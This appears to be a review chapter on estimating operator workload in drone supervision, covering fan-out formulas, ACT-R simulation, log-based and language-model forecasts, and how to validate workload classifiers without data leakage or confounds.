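Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, apply the same idea to each robot. They define the attention a robot demands as the interaction effort (*IE*), which is roughly the time it takes to help the robot, divided by that effort plus the neglect time (*NT*). Fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, is the inverse:

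attention demand = *IE* / (*IE* + *NT*)

fan-out = (*IE* + *NT*) / *IE*

Suppose a drone can safely go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of help. It takes up 15 / 75 = 20% of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 75 / 15 = 5. The basic formula in Cummings and Mitchell, *NT* / *IT* + 1, uses interaction time (*IT*) in place of effort and is equivalent, giving 60 / 15 + 1 = 5.

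Five drones would keep the operator busy all the time, but only if each one needed help exactly when she finished with the previous one. In practice some drones will have to wait, so Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the interaction time. If drones wait an average of 5 seconds for each interaction, the fan-out is 60 / (15 + 5) + 1 = 4. With an average wait of 15 seconds, it is 3.

The waiting time itself depends on the number of drones, so the company can't simply measure it with one fleet and apply it to another. Suppose that neglect and interaction times vary randomly around 60 and 15 seconds (with exponential distributions) and that drones queue when the operator is busy. A standard queueing calculation gives these results:

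| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait | Corrected fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 s | 3.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 12 s | 3.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 19 s | 2.8 |

With four drones, the waits are long enough to reduce the corrected fan-out to 3.2, so three is the largest fleet that doesn't exceed the limit calculated for its size. A 70% limit on busy time, as in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, would barely allow four. Both results assume that the operator notices every request immediately. If she took another 20 seconds on average to notice each one, the corrected fan-out with three drones would fall to about 2.4.

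Cummings and Mitchell's correction is rough. A drone that waits in a queue does not occupy the operator, yet the formula counts the delay as extra work. They justify this by noting that waiting lengthens the time a drone spends performing below standard. They also define waiting time as a sum over all queues and lapses of attention, while the other two quantities are averages, so a developer must convert it to an average per interaction before using the formula.

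Their experiment did not directly test the limit either. Every participant had four drones, so the results could not show whether performance broke down at the predicted number. The results did fit the formula in one respect. The operators whose display highlighted busy periods built up long queues and also had the lowest calculated capacity.

### What fan-out leaves out

Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich divide the effort into choosing which robot to help, working out what is happening to it, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan through the controls. The first two get harder as the fleet grows, so an interaction that takes 15 seconds with two drones might take 20 seconds with six. The fan-out would then be 4 instead of 5, even before counting any time drones spend waiting.

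Cummings and Mitchell's software recorded that operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to send a drone a solution after selecting it. Operators probably spent some of that time recalling what the drone had been doing, but their cursor movements could not show when they had finished recalling and started solving the problem. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that physiological measures might help separate the two.

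Neglect time also depends on the operator and on how the drone is flown. Operators who do not trust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens neglect time. A company could lengthen it just by flying its drones more slowly, which would raise the fan-out but might not raise the number of parcels delivered per hour.

Olsen and Goodrich suggest two ways to measure fan-out directly. Researchers can add robots until the results stop improving, or give the user more robots than she can handle and count how many are working effectively on average. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the equation in reverse to calculate interaction effort from measured fan-out and the time robots stay active. This is useful for comparing interfaces, but putting the calculated effort back in does not test the equation, because the result will be the measured fan-out.

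### Simulating the operator with ACT-R

Timeline and queueing models need someone to estimate how demanding an activity is or how long it takes. A *cognitive architecture* is software that can produce durations and load by simulating the steps of perception, memory and action. One of the most widely used, ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), has separate modules for vision, hearing, memory, movement and other functions. Each module handles one request at a time and places its result in a *buffer*, a store that holds a single piece of information.

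Rules of the form "if this, then that" coordinate the modules. For the drone operator, part of the simulation might run as follows:

1. A red icon appears, and the vision module identifies it as a battery warning.
2. A rule applies: if there is a battery warning and no more urgent goal, then recall the procedure for it.
3. The memory module searches for the procedure, which takes longer if the operator has not used it recently.
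4. Another rule sends a request to the movement module, which moves the mouse to the drone.

ACT-R thus combines features of both accounts of capacity. Its modules can work at the same time, like separate resources, but each is a bottleneck for its own work.

The modeller can then calculate load from how busy the modules are. Suppose that in a 10-second window the vision module is active for 6 seconds, memory for 4 and movement for 2. If activity in memory counts double, the load is 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6. The modeller can also look at each module separately. If memory is busy 80% of the time, the operator will probably find it hard to take on another task that relies on memory, even if her hands are free.

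*Cognitive Metrics Profiling of a Complex Task* (Stevens, Morris and colleagues, 2019) compared this kind of forecast with bodily signals. Ten people at a US Air Force base each managed a fleet of simulated unmanned vehicles through two 60-minute missions, one with more and harder tasks. They sent vehicles to inspect security incidents, carried out scheduled patrols and answered requests for information. Sensors recorded their EEG and heartbeats during the missions. An ACT-R model performed the same missions.

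| | Easier mission | Harder mission |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average load | 1.59 | 2.30 |
| People's NASA-TLX score | 20.6 | 53.3 |
| People's accuracy | 94% | 84% |
| Model's accuracy | 98% | 90% |

The model put the missions in the right order, but simply counting the tasks would have given the same order. As a harder test, Stevens and colleagues compared the model's load estimates with signals from moment to moment. They rounded the estimate for each 10-second window to one of five levels and checked whether nine measures changed with it. Only one, an EEG "engagement index", was clearly related to both the model's estimates and the difficulty of the mission. Most of the others showed weak trends in the expected direction.

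One clear result out of nine is modest support. The index is also an awkward measure of load because it divides beta power by combined alpha and theta power, so the usual rise in theta under load would lower it. The model could still be right despite the weak results, since bodily measures are often inconsistent with each other too. Stevens and his co-authors later cited a 2022 analysis as evidence that such forecasts are consistent with physiological signals.

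Stevens and colleagues set the model's memory speed and how early it began scheduled tasks to the values that best matched the participants' accuracy. They also left eight complex tasks out of the performance comparison because these were hard to model. Forecasting load in a new control room would be harder, because the company designing it would have no participants to match and couldn't leave out its hardest tasks.

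In a second study, the forecast and the ratings disagreed. Stevens, Fisher and Frame (2023), in *A Cognitive Model for Guiding Automation*, had eight people search for targets by eye and by ear, combine the results and make a decision. The model predicted a load of 1.06 for the difficult version and 0.87 for the easy one. Participants responded more slowly in the difficult version, but their average NASA-TLX scores were almost the same, at about 59 and 60. With only eight people, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Stevens, Fisher and Frame say that if more data still show no difference, they may need to change how much each module contributes to the total load.

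The detailed simulation in the same study lets a designer compare options that a single workload score could not distinguish. The model's load had short peaks during the visual search and the decision, while the harder listening task produced the longest stretch of extra load. Simplifying the listening task would therefore reduce the total load most, while simplifying the search or the decision would lower a peak.

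However, the model assigned zero load to waiting. That is a serious gap for modelling supervisors, because staying alert can itself be tiring. Utilisation has the same gap, because an operator who spends an hour watching six drones that need no intervention counts as idle. ACT-R models also usually represent average behaviour, as *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* notes, so a forecast for one operator needs information about that operator.

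### Statistical models of task logs

Once a system is running, even in a simulator, a developer can predict workload from its logs instead of from a theory. The developer fits a statistical model to find which patterns in the logs tend to accompany high workload ratings. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson tried this at NASA in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, with pilots who supervised simulated food deliveries over San Diego.

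Chandarana and colleagues tested twelve pilots, but changed the scenarios after the first two and analysed only the other ten. Each pilot supervised 12 drones in four trials of about 15 minutes. Twice per trial, part of the airspace closed and the pilot had to reroute two or four drones around it. In half the trials, software suggested new routes. Because of pandemic restrictions, the pilots watched by video and told a researcher which controls to use. They filled in the NASA-TLX after each trial.

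The log gave seven features, including how many drones needed new routes, how soon the pilot began to respond, when the first new route was ready and how many changes the pilot sent. Chandarana and colleagues split the ratings on each TLX scale at the median into high and low, and trained a classifier to predict the category from these features. They left out physical demand and performance because those ratings hardly varied.

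| TLX scale | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|
| Effort | 76.3% |
| Mental demand | 74.7% |
| Time pressure | 65.6% |
| Frustration | 64.3% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the logs seem to contain some information about load. The time until the first new route was ready appeared in all four of the best models. Chandarana and colleagues suggest that this measure reflects how long pilots took to shift their attention to the problem, the same delay that Cummings and Mitchell could not isolate.

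The accuracies are probably too high, for two reasons. First, Chandarana and colleagues tested each model by repeatedly dividing the data at random, training on most of it and testing on the rest. The same pilot could be in both parts, so a model could partly learn which pilots rate everything high. Second, they tried every combination of the seven features with nine ways of dividing the data, which makes 1,143 versions for each scale, and reported the best one without testing it on fresh data. With only 40 questionnaires, from ten pilots with four trials each, some versions would have done well by luck. They repeated the random divisions 100 times, which reduces the effect of luck in any one division but does not correct for choosing the best version.

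The setting may also have affected the results. The pilots spoke instructions to a researcher instead of using the controls themselves, which slowed them down and divided the work between two people. If they had used the controls, the same response times might have gone with different ratings.

Most of the features come from the operator's behaviour rather than the task. The company knows in advance how many drones a storm will affect, but it learns the operator's response time only after she has responded. The model therefore estimates the load of a problem she has already dealt with. To forecast load, a developer would first have to predict her response times, or use earlier events to predict later load, as Boehm and colleagues did over a few seconds.

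### Simulated users run by language models

In Synthetic TLX, which Kuo and colleagues introduced in 2026, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) tries the task and then forecasts the NASA-TLX ratings that people would give. The forecast requires only a working version of the system and a prompt, with no log or hand-built model of the task.

Kuo and colleagues compared such forecasts with ratings from 162 people, who wrote an email from information in an attachment, bought items on a website, or solved a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did a basic, a more complex, and a needlessly awkward version of one kind of task. In the more complex version of the shopping task, for example, some items were available only in sets and the site had to verify the user's address. In the awkward version, product names appeared only when the user moved the mouse over a picture.

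The researchers tried four ways of prompting the language model. It played either an AI system or a human user, and either read the task materials or carried out the task, for example by clicking through the website. Playing a human and carrying out the task gave the closest match to people's ratings in all three tasks, with a correlation of up to 0.834. The table shows the raw TLX scores from that method.

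| Task | People: basic, complex, awkward | Language model: basic, complex, awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 48, 53, 51 | 10, 15, 19 |
| Website | 20, 26, 33 | 20, 31, 25 |
| Chatbot | 46, 57, 52 | 17, 23, 22 |

People and the language model both gave the complex and awkward versions higher scores than the basic one. For the website, people found the awkward version clearly more demanding than the complex one, while the model scored the complex one higher. The model's explanations did not mention the hidden product names, which may partly explain the difference. The order was also reversed for the email task, although the difference in people's ratings there was too small to be sure of. Kuo and colleagues found the same reversal when they repeated the email experiment with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5.

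The disagreement was larger between tasks. People rated the basic email task more than twice as demanding as the basic website task, while the language model scored the email task half as high as the website task. Different people did the two tasks, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

The correlation of 0.834 is less impressive than it looks. Kuo and colleagues calculated each correlation from 54 pairs of averages, one pair for each of the six TLX scales in each of nine scenarios. People doing desk work will nearly always rate physical demand low and mental demand higher. A language model could achieve a sizeable correlation by reproducing only that pattern, without distinguishing easy scenarios from hard ones.

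People also differed on which version was more demanding. Of the 54 who did the email task, 16 matched the language model's result, as did 11 of the 54 who used the website. A simulated user may represent some people reasonably well and still be wrong about the average.

Kuo and colleagues recommend using the forecasts to compare a design with its earlier version, and warn against using them to choose between two different changes. The drone company could reasonably use a forecast to judge whether a new alert would add to the load of the existing console. It would have less reason to trust a forecast that the alert would add more load than a new map would. None of the tasks involved watching automation for long periods, so a forecast of load during a quiet shift would be a guess.

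Calibration can bring the scores closer to the human scale. Kuo and colleagues fitted a separate straight line for each task to convert the language model's scores into people's ratings, and the average error fell substantially. But they measured the improvement on the same ratings they had used to fit the lines. To calibrate the forecast for a new console this way, the company would first have to collect ratings from people who had used it.

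## Designing the experiment that tests a model

Many of the scores reported so far are hard to interpret because of how researchers tested the models. Some labels described the task instead of the operator, and some researchers tested a model on people whose data they had also used to train it. Researchers can avoid most of these problems, but only if they plan for them before collecting data.

Suppose the drone company has a model that estimates an operator's load from her heart rate and mouse movements. It has a simulator and 30 operators available to test whether the estimates are accurate.

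### Vary the task load and little else

The company needs periods of low and high load, so it might give operators two, four or six drones. But more drones also mean more clicks, more movement on the screen and more talking on the radio. *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state* (Brouwer, Zander and colleagues, 2015) warns that body movements and extra visual input can change the signals by themselves. The model could then score well by detecting hand movements instead of cognitive load.

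Published experiments have this problem too. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* (Pontiggia, Gomez-Merino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies that used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulator in which people watch gauges, manage fuel, answer radio calls and keep a target centred with a joystick. In three of the studies, software did the joystick task in the low-load condition and participants did it by hand in the high-load condition. Among the studies that reported event rates, participants had to respond to a median of 3 events per minute in the low-load condition and 23.5 in the high-load condition. Five of the 19 studies did not describe their settings at all.

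To check for this confound, the company can train a second model using only the amount of hand movement. If that model separates two drones from six as well as the full model does, the experiment cannot show that the full model detects load. A better design keeps the movements similar and varies how much thinking the task requires, for example by always using six drones but making the routes harder to plan in some trials.

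The low-load condition also has to involve work. *ErgoAssist* (2026), which describes a wearable system for posture feedback, reports 90% accuracy on unseen people at telling "Rest" from "Active" and presents this as distinguishing cognitive load. But resting and working people differ in many ways besides load. A supervisor watching two quiet drones is still working, so a model trained on rest and work might class her entire shift as high load. Adding an easy working condition would reveal this problem, because the model would give almost the same output for two drones as for six.

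People may not relax much during a rest period. Booth, Mehmood and Zeinali (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Workload Classification*, analysed recordings of people doing mental arithmetic. Average heart rate was 113.3 beats per minute during the sums and still 104.7 while people looked at a fixation mark between them. Booth and colleagues attribute the high baseline to the rest periods coming right next to the arithmetic.

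### Check that the criterion measure responds

Next, before anyone looks at the model's output, the company should check that its criterion measure changed with the number of drones. This is called a *manipulation check*. If operators gave the same ratings with two drones as with six, there may have been no difference in load for the model to detect. A poor score would then be weak evidence against the model, and a good score would suggest that the model had detected something other than load.

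A harder setting does not always produce a higher load. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, reanalysed EEG from three n-back experiments, one of which included a 6-back task that they describe as impossible. They suspect that some participants stopped trying, which would have made it less taxing than the 3-back. If the researcher labels 6-back as the highest load, a model that correctly detects the drop in effort is scored as wrong. Signs that participants have stopped trying include performance close to guessing and a criterion measure that levels off or reverses at the hardest setting.

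A rise in the group average is also not enough if the labels apply to individuals. Suppose operators respond to the buzz more slowly on average with six drones than with two, but six of the 30 operators respond faster. The label "high load" may be wrong for those six operators. The company could use each operator's own response times as labels instead of the number of drones. It could also report the results with and without those six, as long as it decides to do so before it sees how well the model did for them.

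### Keep the labels graded

Researchers often reduce load to "low" and "high", which makes the analysis easier but discards information. Suppose an operator rates the mental demand of four periods at 20, 45, 55 and 90. With a cut-off of 50, the periods rated 45 and 55 get opposite labels, and those rated 55 and 90 get the same one. A model is then marked wrong for confusing 45 with 55 but not for confusing 55 with 90. The company probably cares more about distinguishing 55 from 90, because it has to decide when an operator has too much to do.

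An experiment with only two levels also misses what happens between and beyond them. A model trained on two and six drones might give the same output for four drones as for six. If boredom slows people's responses, an experiment needs a very quiet condition to detect it. With several levels, the researcher can plot the model's output against the criterion measure and see whether they rise together. The arithmetic dataset that Booth and colleagues used suits this test because its problems come from seven bands of difficulty.

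The choice of label also makes it hard to compare scores between studies. *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types* (Pušica, Mijović and colleagues, 2025), a review of EEG models, found that the best models were significantly less accurate in multitasking studies that labelled load by the amount of task load than in single-task studies. A model that scores 75% in a multitasking experiment could therefore be better than one that scores 90% on a single task.

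### Randomise the order

If every operator starts with two drones and finishes with six, task load rises with time, but so do tiredness and practice, and sensors drift. Brouwer and colleagues give the example of a difficult condition that always comes first, where a fast heart rate may only mean that people are not yet used to the laboratory. In the review by Pontiggia and colleagues, two studies always went from low to high load and one always from high to low.

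A simple test for this confound is to predict the labels from elapsed time alone. With a fixed order, elapsed time predicts every label correctly, and any signal that changes steadily during the session can stand in for it.

Three levels can come in six orders. If five operators follow each order, every level appears equally often at the beginning, middle and end, and follows each of the others equally often. Balancing which level follows which matters because the previous number of drones can affect ratings of the current one, as it did in the swarm experiment.

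Each level should also recur several times during a session. In one of the experiments that Schroeder and colleagues reanalysed, participants completed all their runs of one n-back level before starting another. Models scored about 10 percentage points higher on a single day of this data than on data from three separate days, even with careful splits between training and test data. This is probably because all the data recorded at one level on the first day also came from the same part of the session.

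Shorter periods make it easier to separate the effects of load from the effects of time, but the company cannot shorten them indefinitely, because skin conductance takes minutes to settle and operators can't fill in a questionnaire every 20 seconds.

### Hold out participants

To find out whether the model will work for a newly hired operator, the company must test it on people whose data was not used to build it. This is called *participant-wise validation*, and the usual method is *cross-validation*. The company divides its 30 operators into five groups of six, called folds. It trains the model on four groups and tests it on the fifth, repeats this until each group has been the test group once, and averages the results.

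Many researchers instead cut every recording into short windows, pool them and assign them at random to training and test sets, so each person appears in both sets. This is a form of *data leakage*, in which information about the test data gets into the training data, and it can greatly inflate scores.

Splitting overlapping windows at random leaks test data into the training set. Suppose each window lasts ten seconds and a new one starts every second, so that neighbouring windows share nine seconds of data. If 80% of the windows are randomly assigned to the training set, the chance that neither neighbour of a test window is in it is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. About 96% of test windows therefore have a near-copy in the training set, almost always with the same label. A flexible model can score well by matching each test window to its near-copy and repeating the label, without learning anything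 about load.

Removing the overlap does not solve the problem, because windows recorded within a few minutes of each other still look alike. Electrode position, the person's drowsiness and room temperature can change over a session, but they are similar in neighbouring windows. These windows usually also have the same label, because load levels last for minutes at a time. The model can therefore learn what each period looked like and which label it had.

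A test with scrambled labels shows how strong this effect can be. White and Power (2023), in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*, used EEG from 15 people who had watched three- to four-minute film clips chosen to cause different emotions. They cut the EEG from each clip into non-overlapping one-second windows, then swapped the labels of a random half of the clips in each category so that the labels no longer had anything to do with emotion. When they split the windows randomly between training and test sets, models trained to distinguish negative from neutral clips were 90.9% accurate with the true labels and 92.1% with the scrambled ones. When they kept all the windows from a clip in the same set, accuracy with scrambled labels was close to chance in most cases.

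### A measurement of the inflation

*A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (Khan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much random splitting inflates the scores of cognitive load classifiers. The 38 participants drove on a simulated motorway at night in heavy rain while doing a 0-back, 1-back or 2-back task. A headset measured blood oxygen at the front of the brain, and a neural network classified the n-back level from these measurements. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

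The table shows the accuracy with 20-second windows. The network, the feature selection and the learning rate were the same in all four cases.

| | Windows split at random | Unseen drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping windows | 100.0% | 50.5% |
| Separate windows | 93.4% | 49.5% |

Random splitting added about 50 percentage points with overlapping windows and 44 with separate ones, so most of the inflation remained without the overlap. The network learned something that applied to new drivers, but far less than the perfect score suggests. The best result for unseen drivers, obtained with other settings, was 56.1%. This may be slightly too high because it was the best of about 70 combinations that Khan and colleagues compared on the test data.

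The inflation is usually smaller than this. Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019), in *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, found it was about 10% for models that recognise physical activities from wearable sensors, and 16% with overlapping windows. The inflation also depends on the model. Schroeder and colleagues tested four types of model on n-back data from 74 people, training a separate model for each person on non-overlapping two-second windows. When they trained on the first part of the data and tested on later parts, two of the models were almost equally accurate, at 65.9% and 65.7%. With randomly split windows, the same two models reached 85.2% and 74.6%, so a developer who relied on the random split would have wrongly concluded that one was clearly better.

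Readers often can't tell which kind of split a study used. Schroeder and colleagues cite a review by Demirezen, Taşkaya Temizel and Brouwer (2024), *Reproducible machine learning research in mental workload classification using EEG*, in which 93% of studies named their validation method but only 25% detailed how they split the data.

### Models for one person

The drone company might prefer to train a model for each operator on her own earlier shifts. In that case, the company doesn't need to hold out people, but it still has to hold out whole periods, and ideally whole days. Training on earlier data and testing on later data comes closest to real use.

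Holding out whole periods can make a model look worse than it is. White and Power recorded 12 people who read, listened to a text or rested. They estimated the true accuracy from five-second trials in random order, each of which supplied only one window, and compared it with results from minute-long trials. For listening and resting, which were hard to tell apart, random splitting significantly overestimated accuracy, by 8 to 12 percentage points, and holding out whole trials significantly underestimated it, by 6 to 11 points. For reading and resting, which were easy to tell apart, random splitting was about right. White and Power recommend reporting both results, along with the accuracy for scrambled labels. If a developer reports only one, holding out whole periods is the better choice, because the model will be used on periods that were not in its training data.

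### Other leaks, and false precision

Data can also leak before the split. If the company picks the ten features that best separate high from low load in all 30 operators, and then divides the operators into folds, the test operators have already influenced the model. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends selecting features separately within each training set. Khan and colleagues describe a procedure that selects features before the split. The method in the table above did not use the labels, so selecting features early probably had little effect on those figures.

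Developers also need to choose settings, such as window length, using people who are not in the final test. In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024), models tuned on randomly split windows were very accurate on the windows held out for tuning but no better than chance on new people.

Even when a model is tested on people it was not trained on, windows from the same person are not independent tests, as *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out. Suppose the model is right in 80% of 10,000 windows from ten unseen operators. If the windows were independent, the 95% margin of error would be less than one percentage point. But if accuracy varies between operators with a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin for average accuracy across operators is about 9 points, because there are only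 ten operators.

The company should also look at the results for each person. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with EEG-like data from 30 people. Accuracy was 97% with randomly split windows and 71% for unseen people, and individual accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. A model with an average accuracy of 71% can therefore be no better than guessing for some operators.

### Compare the model with a trivial baseline

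An accuracy of 80% sounds good until one learns that 80% of the minutes were low-load, so that a model that always answered "low" would do equally well. Every score needs a comparison with the simplest method that could produce it. For the drone company, useful baselines include:

- the most common label
- the time since the start of the session
- the number of drones on the screen
- the operator's most recent rating or response time, if the model has access to it

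The baselines must be evaluated on the same test operators and labels as the model. The company already knows how many drones each operator has. If that number alone gives an AUROC of 0.79 and the heart and mouse data give 0.80, the sensors have added almost nothing.

A more demanding test is to look only at periods with six drones. The number of drones is then constant, so it predicts slow responses no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. If the model still distinguishes periods with slow responses from periods with fast ones, it captures variation in response speed that the number of drones does not explain. If the model's AUROC also falls to about 0.5, its earlier success came from the difference between experimental conditions.

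A model can perform better than guessing but worse than a simple baseline. Reporting that result may save the company from buying 30 heart monitors.

### Test against an outcome that matters

A model that accurately predicts ratings or response times may still not be useful to the company, which wants to prevent missed alerts and long waits for drones that need help. The company should therefore check whether high estimates of cognitive load precede these events.

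These events are often rare. Suppose operators miss an alert in 20 of 2,000 simulated minutes. A model that never predicts a miss is 99% accurate but useless. Now suppose the company's model flags 200 of those minutes in advance, and 12 of them contain a missed alert. The miss rate is 6% in flagged minutes, compared with 1% overall. The model predicts more than half of the misses, with 188 false alarms.

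That might be worthwhile, but the model needs to be compared with a baseline here too. Operators can only miss alerts that occur, and gusts cause many alerts. If flagging the 200 windiest minutes also catches 12 misses, a weather forecast would work as well as the model. Even a model that beats the forecast may not help when software acts on its estimates, so testing whether it does requires a separate experiment with the adaptive system.

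### Forty-six people refuelling drones

Boehm and colleagues took most of these steps in an experiment on changes in load over a few seconds. They tested whether recent events in a task could predict how quickly a person would respond to the next signal of a detection response task. If so, software could estimate spare capacity from the events, and operators would no longer need to answer the signals once the model was ready.

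Forty-six people each did two one-hour sessions on different days. They looked after three, five or seven simulated drones, which moved around the screen and constantly lost fuel. A full tank lasted 20 seconds. Participants could refuel a drone only when its tank was less than a quarter full, which left them five seconds before it crashed. They had to hold the mouse over a drone to see its fuel level. They earned 2,000 points for a successful refuelling, and lost 1,000 for a crash and 500 for trying to refuel too early. They also responded to a buzz every 3 to 5 seconds, but were told to put the drones first.

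After three practice blocks, each session had 21 two-minute blocks. Every set of three blocks included each number of drones once, in varying order, so task load did not rise or fall steadily over time.

People responded more slowly and missed more signals when they had more drones, so the manipulation check succeeded. Practice made responses on the second day about 5% faster with three drones and 4% faster with five or seven. Fatigue made people miss more signals as each session went on, and on the second day it also slowed their responses. Boehm and colleagues suggest that learning may have hidden this slowing on the first day.

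Because of these effects, they included the number of drones and the block number in all their main models. This gave them a sensible baseline, since adding a recent event to a model was useful only if it improved on predictions from the number of drones and the time on task.

### What predicted slower responses

Boehm and colleagues first tried five simple events, such as a crash or a successful refuelling, and recorded whether each had happened in the last 3, 4 or 5 seconds. These helped only a little. The more useful events involved checking fuel levels and trying to refuel too early, which suggested that people under high load were losing track of how much fuel each drone had.

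They therefore created six more detailed predictors. One was a weighted average of the fuel levels that gives more weight to drones that are nearly empty:

weighted fuel = ((*f*₁^*p* + *f*₂^*p* + … + *f*ₖ^*p*) / *K*)^(1/*p*), with *p* = 1/4

Here *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the fuel levels and *K* is the number of drones. If three drones all have 50% fuel, the weighted fuel is 50. If they have 90%, 50% and 10%, the plain average is still 50, but the weighted fuel is about 39. With *p* = 2, the weighted fuel would be about 60, because the fullest drone would count most. Predictions were better with *p* at 1/4 or 1/8 than at 2 or 4, as one would expect if people worry most about the drones closest to crashing.

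Three predictors improved the forecasts of response time for unseen participants:

- Responses were slower when the weighted fuel was low.
- They were slower when the person had checked more drones that were ready for refuelling in the last 3 seconds.
- They were also slower after more attempts to refuel too early, although this predictor helped in only one of the two types of model.

A typical change (one standard deviation) in any of these had about as large an effect as adding two drones. Load therefore seems to vary substantially within a two-minute block, and a single label for the whole block would hide this.

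No recent event improved predictions of missed signals. The best models used only the number of drones and the block number. Adding any of the detailed predictors made the prediction errors much larger. A miss on the previous signal was strongly associated with another miss, but it did not help predict misses in people whose data were not used to fit the model. Boehm and colleagues suggest that people sometimes simply forgot about the buzz.

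This failure is a serious limitation for detecting overload, because a missed signal may indicate less spare capacity than a slow response does. The analysis also excluded people who had missed more than 45% of the signals at two or more of the three drone counts. This removed seven people on the first day and five on the second, some of whom may have been among the most overloaded.

### Weaknesses in the analysis

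Boehm and colleagues say in some places that they trained each model on one fifth of the participants and tested it on the other four fifths, and in other places that they did the reverse. With 39 people on the first day, the training group had either about 8 people or about 31. Either way, each model was tested on participants who were not in its training data, so there was no leak between the two sets. But a model that works after training on 8 people is more impressive than one trained on 31. The difference also affects how to interpret an odd result on the second day, when the best predictors differed in one fold. That fold may have been an unusual group to learn from or an unusual group to predict.

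The test participants' data were also not completely new to the researchers. Boehm and colleagues designed the detailed predictors after seeing which simple events worked in the same experiment, and then compared every combination of the six. Testing on new participants would be stricter.

It is also hard to tell how accurate the predictions were, because the paper gives errors relative to an average. These show which model was better, but not how far its predictions were from people's actual response times. The paper gives the size of each effect in milliseconds, but the models predicted the logarithm of response time, so the comparison with adding two drones is more reliable than the individual figures.

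Boehm and colleagues acknowledge that shifts in priority could also explain some of the slower responses. When several drones are about to crash, a person may decide to ignore the buzz for a moment, so the model may partly predict when people put off answering rather than how much spare capacity they have.

### Did the model forecast crashes?

Finally, Boehm and colleagues tested their predictors against an outcome that mattered in the game, the number of drones that crashed in the 5 seconds after each buzz. They compared a model based on the simple events with one based on the three detailed predictors. Both models also included the number of drones and the block number.

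They judged the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better.

| | Simple events | Detailed predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 32,899 | 24,547 |
| Day 2 | 29,025 | 21,976 |

The differences are huge, but AIC values are comparable only if both models use the same data, because each additional observation usually raises the AIC. The paper does not say whether the two models used the same data. For the earlier analysis of the detailed predictors, Boehm and colleagues removed the first signal of every block and a few hundred others that lacked fuel data. If they removed these signals from the data for only one of the crash models, the comparison is not valid as it stands.

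A rough calculation suggests this would not explain the whole difference. With 39 people, 21 blocks and nearly 30 signals per block, there were about 23,000 signals on the first day. About 1,100 of them, or 5%, were excluded, while the AIC is 25% lower. The excluded signals would have to be very unusual to account for that gap, unless the models also included different participants.

The larger problem is that weighted fuel can predict many of the crashes without any information about the people. Any drone with less than a quarter of a tank will crash within 5 seconds unless someone refuels it, and the forecast covers exactly 5 seconds. The forecast also did not include response times to the buzz, so it did not test whether people with less spare capacity lose more drones. Boehm and colleagues compared how well the models fitted the data but did not test the crash forecasts on unseen participants.

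A stronger test would start with a baseline model that uses the fuel level of every drone. The researcher would then add the predicted response time and see whether it improved crash forecasts for new people. Both models would use the same signals. If the forecasts improved, the load estimate would contain information about crashes that the fuel levels did not.

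## Testing a model on a task it was not built on

Suppose the drone company has a model that estimates load well for new operators in its drone simulator, and wants to use it for staff who supervise delivery robots on pavements, without collecting new data. This is *transfer*, which means using a model on a task, person or setting absent from the data it was built on. A model can work for new people and still fail on a new task, so the company needs to know which kind of transfer its tests covered.

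### Four things that can change

| What is new | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Ana's shifts in March | Ana's shifts in April |
| Person | 24 operators in the drone simulator | Six other operators in the same simulator |
| Group or laboratory | Operators at one site | Operators at another site, where a different team fits the sensors |
| Task | Supervising drones | Supervising pavement robots |

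The tests usually get harder from top to bottom, but even a new session can be difficult. Casson, in *Artificial Neural Network classification of operator workload*, cites evidence that workload monitors perform worse as time passes after the training session. A developer who reports accuracy in a new session should therefore say how long after training that session took place. Casson treats the time until a model needs retraining as a design goal, alongside accuracy and the amount of training data.

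Participant-wise validation tests a model on a new person. Developers rarely tested early EEG models this way because they built a separate model for each person. In *Cross subject workload classification*, Wang and Hope (2011) instead built one model for a group of eight people, who did the Multi-Attribute Task Battery at three levels of difficulty. A shared model is more convenient, but it still needs testing on new people.

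Participant-wise validation within one study tests a model on new people, but in the same room and with the same team attaching the sensors and positioning the camera. The model can come to depend on these conditions without anyone noticing, and only data from another group or laboratory will reveal that dependence.

The standard way to test a model on a new task is *leave-one-task-out* testing. With four tasks, the developer trains the model on three, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each task has been the test task once. The developer must also choose features and settings without using the left-out task, since otherwise the model is already adjusted to the task that is supposed to be new.

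A model that passes the harder test of working on a new task can still fail easier ones. A researcher can give someone the new task an hour after the old one, while the person, the laboratory and the position of the electrodes stay the same. A good result would not show that the model works for a different person a month later.

### Why pooling tasks does not test transfer

A model trained on data from several tasks can do well when tested on new people doing the same tasks by learning a separate rule for each task. Doing well on this test therefore does not show that the model generalises across tasks, though some developers conclude that it does.

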